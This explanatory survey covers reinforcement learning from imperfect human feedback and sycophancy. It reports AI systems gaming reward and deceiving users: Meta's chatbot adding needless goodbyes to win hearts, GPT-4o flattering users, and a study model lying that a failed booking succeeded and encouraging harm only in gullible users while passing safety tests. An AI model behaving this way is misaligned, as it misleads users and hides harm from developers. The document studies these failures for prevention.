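| Random | Tends to pick the better clip, but less reliably the closer their rewards are | Tends to give the right label, but less reliably the closer the score is to 0.5 |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | Does the same |
| Mistaken | Picks the wrong clip one time in ten | Gives the wrong label one time in ten, or one in five |
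| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are poor | Omits 10 or 25 per cent of labels at random |
| Indifferent | Calls a tie if the rewards are close | Gives a label halfway between good and bad if the score is close to 0.5 |

Lee and colleagues' short-sighted teacher multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step back from the end of the clip, so a reward ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as one at the end.

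Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well with teachers who were perfect, skipped some comparisons or declared ties, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken teachers, who give wrong labels. On a hard task, making a four-legged robot walk, teachers who skipped or declared ties worked better than a perfect teacher who always picked a winner. Teachers should therefore be able to skip a comparison or declare a tie when they aren't sure.

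The adapted teachers differ from the originals in important ways. Because scores run only from 0 to 1, the random teacher calls even a perfect clip "good" only 62 per cent of the time in the milder of Kim and colleagues' two settings. The skipping teacher omits labels regardless of quality, so a missing label gives no information about the clip, whereas in the original a skipped question means that both clips were poor. Kim and colleagues picked one of the five faults at random for each label, which altered 16 per cent of the labels in the milder setting and 28 per cent in the harsher one.

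### Filtering out the wrong labels

A learner needs fewer correct labels if it can recognise wrong ones. Li, Das and Taylor's algorithm, CANDERE-COACH, tries to identify wrong labels during training. It adds to Deep COACH a second neural network that predicts whether the teacher will approve of a given action in a given state. The algorithm ranks a batch of past labels by how well they fit these predictions. If the expected error rate is 30 per cent, it keeps the 70 per cent that fit best. It also reverses some of the labels that fit worst, since the opposite of a wrong yes-or-no label is a right one. Both networks then learn from the kept and reversed labels. The method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions.

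The teacher in the tests was a script that approved an action only if an expert program would have chosen it. The script also flipped a fixed share of its labels at random. With 30 per cent flipped and a limited number of labels, CANDERE-COACH learned well in all three tasks, while Deep COACH was unstable or failed. With 40 per cent flipped, CANDERE-COACH still did better than Deep COACH, but its performance was unstable in pole balancing, and its average score in a moon-landing game was below the score for a successful landing.

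These results were obtained under favourable conditions. The program was given the error rate, errors were equally common in both directions, and training started with a small set of correct labels, about 30 to 40 in pole balancing. When the starting set also contained errors, the method still worked at error rates of 10 and 20 per cent but did worse at 30. With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH eventually performed almost perfectly too, so the filter mainly reduces the number of labels needed.

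Li, Das and Taylor also assume that each action in each state has one correct evaluation. This assumption fits poorly with COACH, which treats feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour. Suppose the dog's owner has praised a mediocre step for a week and now begins to punish it because the dog can do better. Her punishments don't fit the earlier pattern, so the filter may change them to praise.

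### Mistakes that follow a pattern

*Teacher bias* is systematic error in feedback. Suppose a bush hides the centre garden tile from the dog's owner, and she praises the dog when it moves right from the path into that tile. Only one of the 24 moves in the yard gets a wrong label, so if she rates every move equally often, her error rate is about 4 per cent. But the dog can walk up, right, up and right, through the flowers, and be praised for every step. More feedback won't average out the error, because she makes the same mistake every time.

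Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what such patterns do to RIME, a leading method for filtering wrong comparisons. Its designers had random flips in mind. In some tests the scripted teacher flipped labels at random, and in others it made its mistakes on particular kinds of clips. These are the final scores for a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah:

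| Wrong labels | At random | On pairs that the reward model finds hard to separate | On pairs that are hard to separate and also look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 550 | 562 |
| 20% | 555 | 455 | 508 |
| 30% | 473 | 182 | 295 |
| 40% | 309 | 2 | 0 |

Mistakes are especially damaging on pairs that the reward model cannot easily separate, because the teacher's labels are most useful there. They are also hard to detect, since the filter looks for labels that contradict a confident prediction and the model's predictions on these pairs are uncertain.

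When 10 per cent of labels were wrong, patterned mistakes led to lower scores than random ones in 83 per cent of comparisons across three walking and running tasks. Each result came from only five runs, and scores varied widely between them, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance. In one task, some patterns did less harm than random mistakes at most error rates.

The researchers also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first in 25 per cent of cases. In HalfCheetah, RIME came first in only 6 per cent, which is strong evidence against it. In the other two tasks, it came first in 37 and 44 per cent.

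Some patterned mistakes are nearly harmless. A small vision-language model teaching pole balancing gave the wrong answer 46 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. The learner still did far better than with the same share of random mistakes, because most of the model's errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, and misranking two equally good options teaches the learner little that is wrong. A teacher's error rate is therefore of little use for judging the teacher without knowing which comparisons it gets wrong.

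In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short clips of a robot arm opening a window and asked which clip did more to achieve the goal. People clearly favoured clips from later in the task. Those answers are reasonable, but the learner mostly learns from them which stage is closer to the end, not which action to take at each stage. Luan and colleagues address this by comparing clips from the same stage. Their program estimates whether two clips come from the same stage by how easily the learner gets from one situation to the other.

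### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a teacher

A program with several teachers can judge how reliable each one is by comparing their feedback. If two teachers agree about nearly every step and a third agrees with them half the time, the third is probably guessing. If the third disagrees with them nearly every time, the program can reverse that teacher's feedback and learn from it.

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, must be given a figure in advance for how often its teacher is right. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) describes a version that estimates this figure for each of several teachers during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) reports that a program using such estimates learned almost as fast as one given each teacher's true reliability,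 and that feedback from several teachers was useful even when some were adversarial.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, extended the idea to neural networks that learn from comparisons. Their program learns one reward model, R, for everyone and a trust value, α, for each teacher. It assumes that a teacher prefers clip A to clip B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−α[R(A) − R(B)])).

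The program follows a teacher's answers if her α is positive, ignores them if it is near zero, and reverses them if it is negative. The teachers don't have to judge the same clips, because all their answers help fit the same reward model.

In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, three of the four scripted teachers were reliable and the fourth always gave the wrong answer. The program succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as RIME, while a standard method that gave every teacher equal weight hardly ever succeeded. The differences between the methods were smaller when the fourth teacher answered at random instead.

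A consistently wrong teacher can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, learning from two reliable teachers and three random ones produced a score of 263. Replacing one random teacher with a consistently wrong one raised the score to 533. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

### Wrong, or after something else?

If the program reverses the signs of the reward model and every trust value, the two changes cancel and the formula predicts the same answers. For example, a teacher with a trust of 1 prefers the first of two clips with probability 0.88 if its reward is 2 higher than the second's. A teacher with a trust of −1 prefers it with the same probability if its reward is 2 lower. However many answers the program collects, it can't tell from them alone which teachers are right and which are consistently wrong.

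In Hosseini and colleagues' method, the majority determines which teachers the program learns to trust. The program starts out trusting all teachers equally, and its reward model initially rates all clips the same, so the larger group sets the direction of its early learning. It found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable teachers and one who was always wrong. When three of the four teachers were always wrong, it never did, and it learned to distrust the reliable one.

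Majority voting also can't distinguish a teacher who is wrong from one who wants something else. Suppose the owner's husband wants the dog to chase rabbits out of the flowers, so he praises every step that she would punish. His feedback is identical to that of a visitor who shares the owner's goal but has mixed up the two buttons. A program that reverses the visitor's feedback corrects a mistake, but if it reverses the husband's, it works against his wishes. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override legitimate minority views.

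Kim and colleagues make the opposite assumption. They simulated 30 robot users who cared to different degrees about qualities such as steadiness and speed, and who each rated 50 or 100 clips. Their program sorts users with similar ratings into a few groups and trains one policy for each group. This generally served the users better than a single policy for everyone. It also generally served them better than a separate policy for each user, because individual users had given too few ratings to train one well. But such a program would treat the visitor with the mixed-up buttons as a person with unusual tastes, and might train a dog to trample the flowers for her. Both methods work in their own tests, where the researchers decided in advance why the teachers would disagree.

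Only information from outside the feedback can settle the matter. The designer could ask the teacher what she wants, or have her rate a few clips that everyone with the same goal must rate the same way. The designer could also provide a rough reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with such a reward and let people's comparisons adjust it by a limited amount, which they say keeps learning stable when the feedback is noisy. But the designer's rough reward may also be wrong.

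### How much of the evidence comes from people?

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from simulated teachers. Scripts or models supplied the feedback in the tests of CANDERE-COACH, patterned mistakes, trust values and user groups. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues say synthetic feedback is widely used because studies with people are costly and complex. A script also lets researchers set the error rate exactly, but it produces only the mistakes its programmer thought of.

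Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, using either a perfect scripted teacher or the majority opinion of 50 people on each pair of clips. The table shows the results as a share of the walker's score when it learned from the programmed reward itself.

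| Training period | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round of feedback | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Script | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Script | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

People's labels worked about as well as the script's until the last round of feedback, 190,000 steps into a 500,000-step training run. After the first round, when both had judged the same clips, the walker did better with people's labels in all three tasks, even though the script's labels were perfect by the standard the researchers used for scoring. After the last round, the walker did better with the script's labels for the rest of the run. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because the clips increasingly resembled the target behaviour, which made them hard for people to tell apart. The walker that people had taught to walk was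 actually running, with both feet off the ground at times.

People must have fallen behind because they shared some difficulty or preference, not because of random slips. If each person had independently picked the wrong clip 30 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 50 people would still almost always have been right. Training only on pairs that people largely agreed on did not meaningfully improve the results, as one would expect if they shared the same mistakes.

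## Teachers who reward what pleases them

The owner who couldn't see behind the bush praised a wrong step because she thought it was right. People also praise behaviour because they enjoy it. Suppose a chatbot's users approve of a correct but unwelcome answer 60 per cent of the time and a flattering wrong answer 65 per cent of the time. A developer collects the same number of ratings for each and trains the model towards the answer that users approve of more often.

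| Ratings of each answer | Chance that the flattering wrong answer wins (a tie counts as half) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Because the users share a bias, more ratings only make the learner surer of the wrong answer.

When people approve bad answers 65 per cent of the time and reject good ones 40 per cent of the time, the formula that Sumyk and Kosovan used for unequal error rates counts an approval as −7 and a rejection as +13. These values are correct for this pair of answers but absurd for most others, because a thumbs-down usually does mean that an answer was bad. To apply them correctly, the developer would need to know in advance which questions tempt people to prefer flattery.

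Another difference is that a learner can produce flattery at any time, whereas the bush hides the same tile however the dog behaves. Training on approval encourages flattery, and the result is *sycophancy*, telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

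OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight given to each affects how the models behave. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The account includes no test that separates the ratings from the other changes, so it doesn't prove that the ratings were the main cause.

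Adding a new reward signal can weaken an old one even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.04 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 0.05 lower on users' ratings. If the ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward, the honest reply scores 0.022 higher overall. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores 0.005 higher.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

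The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure the same kind of approval it had just trained the model to get.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

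### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta tested a similar signal at different strengths, which makes its effect easier to isolate. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and about 0.1 per cent of replies get one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. All three also learned from a helpfulness model and a safety model, both based on paid annotators' judgments, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

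| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way its designers did not want. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. So the chatbot learned to say goodbye, even to users who had just greeted it. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

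The 28 per cent increase amounts to only about 28 extra hearts in 100,000 replies, alongside roughly 2,080 extra replies containing "bye".

The helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent at the higher weight, but that percentage is hard to interpret because only differences between such scores are meaningful. The averages for the first and last versions differ by 0.25, which is a modest loss. When two replies differ by that much, the model predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring one about 56 per cent of the time.

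Before this training, the heart model had looked very reliable. When Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier chatbots not trained to win hearts, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those chatbots received. A farewell predicted a heart well as long as chatbots said goodbye only when a conversation was ending, but less well when a chatbot could earn reward by adding farewells. The model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so training with it mainly made the chatbot's tone more cheerful.

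### Do people rate agreement more highly?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) directly compared agreeable and less agreeable replies in two experiments with about 800 people each. In the first, participants read about a personal conflict in which online readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then saw a reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the readers. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

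In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But it made them surer they were in the right, by 62 per cent in the first experiment and 25 per cent in the second. It also made them less willing to repair the relationship, by 28 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in the second. Nobody can check who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, but in the first experiment people gave the higher rating to the reply that contradicted the readers' verdict. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* under the same title, with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all.

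More flattery doesn't always win more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales. The researchers tested accuracy separately, including on questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

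| Instructions to the model | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct after pressure from the user | Satisfaction, compared with "accuracy first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

All four versions had about the same knowledge, but they differed greatly in how easily they gave in. People were least satisfied with the version that gave in least and also found it the least respectful. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the model without special instructions.

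The policy discussions had no correct answers, so these results don't show that anyone preferred a false answer to a true one. The instructions changed the model's manner as well as its opinions, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a more tactful model could be both accurate and popular.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also found that people rated neutral or affirmative replies higher than critical ones, but that ratings fell again when replies became sycophantic. This fits with Cheng and colleagues' results, because their sycophantic chatbot took users' side only about as often as commercial models do. Ratings therefore seem to favour ordinary agreeableness over gushing praise, which is easier for a developer to notice.

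### Who presses the button

The experimenters asked every participant for a rating, but a chatbot's users decide whether to give one. Suppose half of them like warm replies and half like plain ones, and those who like warm replies are five times as likely to rate a reply. They will then supply 83 per cent of the ratings, however many are collected.

At Meta, heart reactions were most common in conversations where people treated the chatbot as a companion, asked for recommendations or wanted help with personal writing. Training on these reactions then increased them most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. People who wanted a fact and got it may have had no reason to react.

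The timing of feedback also varies. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta developed its chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that users seldom gave a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and instead waited for the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups favored long answers over clarifying questions. Cursor's Composer, by contrast, asked too many questions.

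Nie and colleagues also found that the balance of positive and negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image requests. A reward model can therefore give a reply the usual score for that type of conversation, regardless of the reply's quality. It can also rely too much on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

### Satisfied with a false belief

People can approve of replies that leave them worse off. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a language model to flag conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average.

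The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory the chatbot had confirmed, but far below average when they had acted against their own values. Users in the second group often said they regretted what they had done, such as sending a message the chatbot had written that didn't sound like them. Users can give a low rating for harm they have noticed, but those who have come to believe something false have no reason to complain.

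The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more careful replies. Sharma and colleagues also warn that people who rate conversations are not typical users and may have more troubling conversations than most. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality.

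### Learning which users to please

A chatbot could learn to flatter only the people who reward flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users because the experiment could harm real people. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with KTO, the method that learns from responses individually labelled good or bad. Another language model played the users and gave the ratings.

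At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The model started out almost entirely well behaved, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another task, it had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some of the users exploitable. In therapy-style conversations, a short background description suggested that the user either was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or made decisions independently. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give the others appropriate advice. The researchers report that this also happened when the descriptions didn't say outright that a user was gullible.

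An example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose independent users approve of good advice 70 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 10 per cent of the time, while the exploitable 2 per cent of users approve of good advice 50 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 90 per cent of the time.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 69.6% |
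| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the exploitable users | 70.4% |

Encouraging every user would badly damage the chatbot's ratings, but encouraging only the targeted users raises average approval by less than one percentage point. A developer who watches the average would therefore see a slight improvement and no sign of harm. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the targeted behaviour.

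The researchers designed the simulated users to approve of harmful replies, so the study can't show how many real people would. It does show that a model can learn through training to identify such people if they exist and the conversation contains clues to who they are. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it. But it can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

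### Why developers still want users' ratings

Annotators have a weakness too, because they are not the people who use the product. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow researchers' guidelines, while users have their own goals and know whether a reply met them. For example, an annotator can see that an email is polite, but only the person who asked for it knows whether it suits the colleague who will read it.

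Negative ratings are especially useful. Even after the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI held that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, users whose share of thumbs-downs on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 7 per cent lower odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it suggests the ratings reflect more than passing irritation. Users' reactions can still be wrong. Meta's heart model sometimes penalised proper refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped.

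Users' conversations can also reveal faults that developers would not have thought to look for. Nie and colleagues discovered that their characters often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. They collected examples of the failure and trained the model on corrected behaviour, and the failure rate on a set of hard cases fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent. Flattery has much less influence on this kind of training than on training that simply maximises approval, because the developers use conversations to find problems but decide for themselves what the right behaviour is.

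### Limiting the damage

The simplest precaution is to give users' approval a small weight. At Meta, the lower weight reduced helpfulness much less than the higher one did. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes with the lower weight, but the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled.

Giving users' ratings a small weight prevents flattery only if another signal favours the honest reply. In the example with invented numbers, the primary signal does, so the honest reply gets the higher reward as long as users' ratings make up less than 44 per cent of the total. If the primary signal scores the two replies equally, as may happen with advice about a quarrel, the flattering reply gets the higher reward even when users' ratings have a weight of only 1 per cent.

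Separate signals for accuracy and safety are therefore necessary, but Meta had separate helpfulness and safety models and the goodbyes still appeared. This may be partly because each model scored replies to its own set of prompts. A reply to a prompt in the heart model's set could earn reward for a needless goodbye without being scored for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply is also very helpful, which would prevent this, but they haven't tested it.

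Williams and colleagues tried two other safeguards. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75 per cent of the data, they did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy task. They did improve the model's results on safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the failed tool and instead tried to talk users out of travelling.

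Nie and colleagues went further and did not use predictions of users' reactions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Besides biases in who gives ratings and when, they found that thumbs-ups tend to come at the end of a conversation, where polite flattery is common, and they compared this to OpenAI's problem with ChatGPT. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. They predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used these predictions only to help choose among several candidate replies. They then trained the model to imitate the chosen replies. This still favours replies that users would like, but it limits how far training can push the model towards replies with high predictions.

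One of their own failures shows why such a limit matters even when annotators supply the reward. They normally checked each new version by how often their reward models scored its replies higher than the previous version's. For version 12, a reward model based on user conversations scored the new replies higher 70.7 per cent of the time, but one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. In a trial with real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats a result above 65 per cent as a warning that the model has learned to exploit the reward model, and the next three versions did better with users.

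This precaution protects engagement, which Meta wanted to increase, but engagement doesn't always benefit users. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted to return to the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise.

The same problem limits the value of delayed ratings. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users who rate a chatbot later would catch some deception, such as a false report that a ticket had been booked, because they would have found out by then. They would be less likely to catch a chatbot that had persuaded them not to travel or confirmed a conspiracy theory they still believe. Long-term measures are also hard to train on. Han and colleagues found it much harder to predict whether people will keep using a chatbot than whether they will give a reply a heart, and it is rarely clear which reply made someone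 stay or leave.

Warning users about the problem may not be enough either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

Expert reviewers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, and OpenAI's failure was to overrule them. The company has since committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. But experts can't read every kind of conversation, and a model that misbehaves with only 2 per cent of users could seem fine to every expert.

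Sycophancy remains common in newer models. On Naveed and Fain's test questions, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with the user's stated opinion 72 to 80 per cent of the time, while an impartial model would average 50 per cent. Instructions to put accuracy first made the model much harder to talk out of a correct answer, but a company that chose between the two versions by user satisfaction would keep the more sycophantic one.
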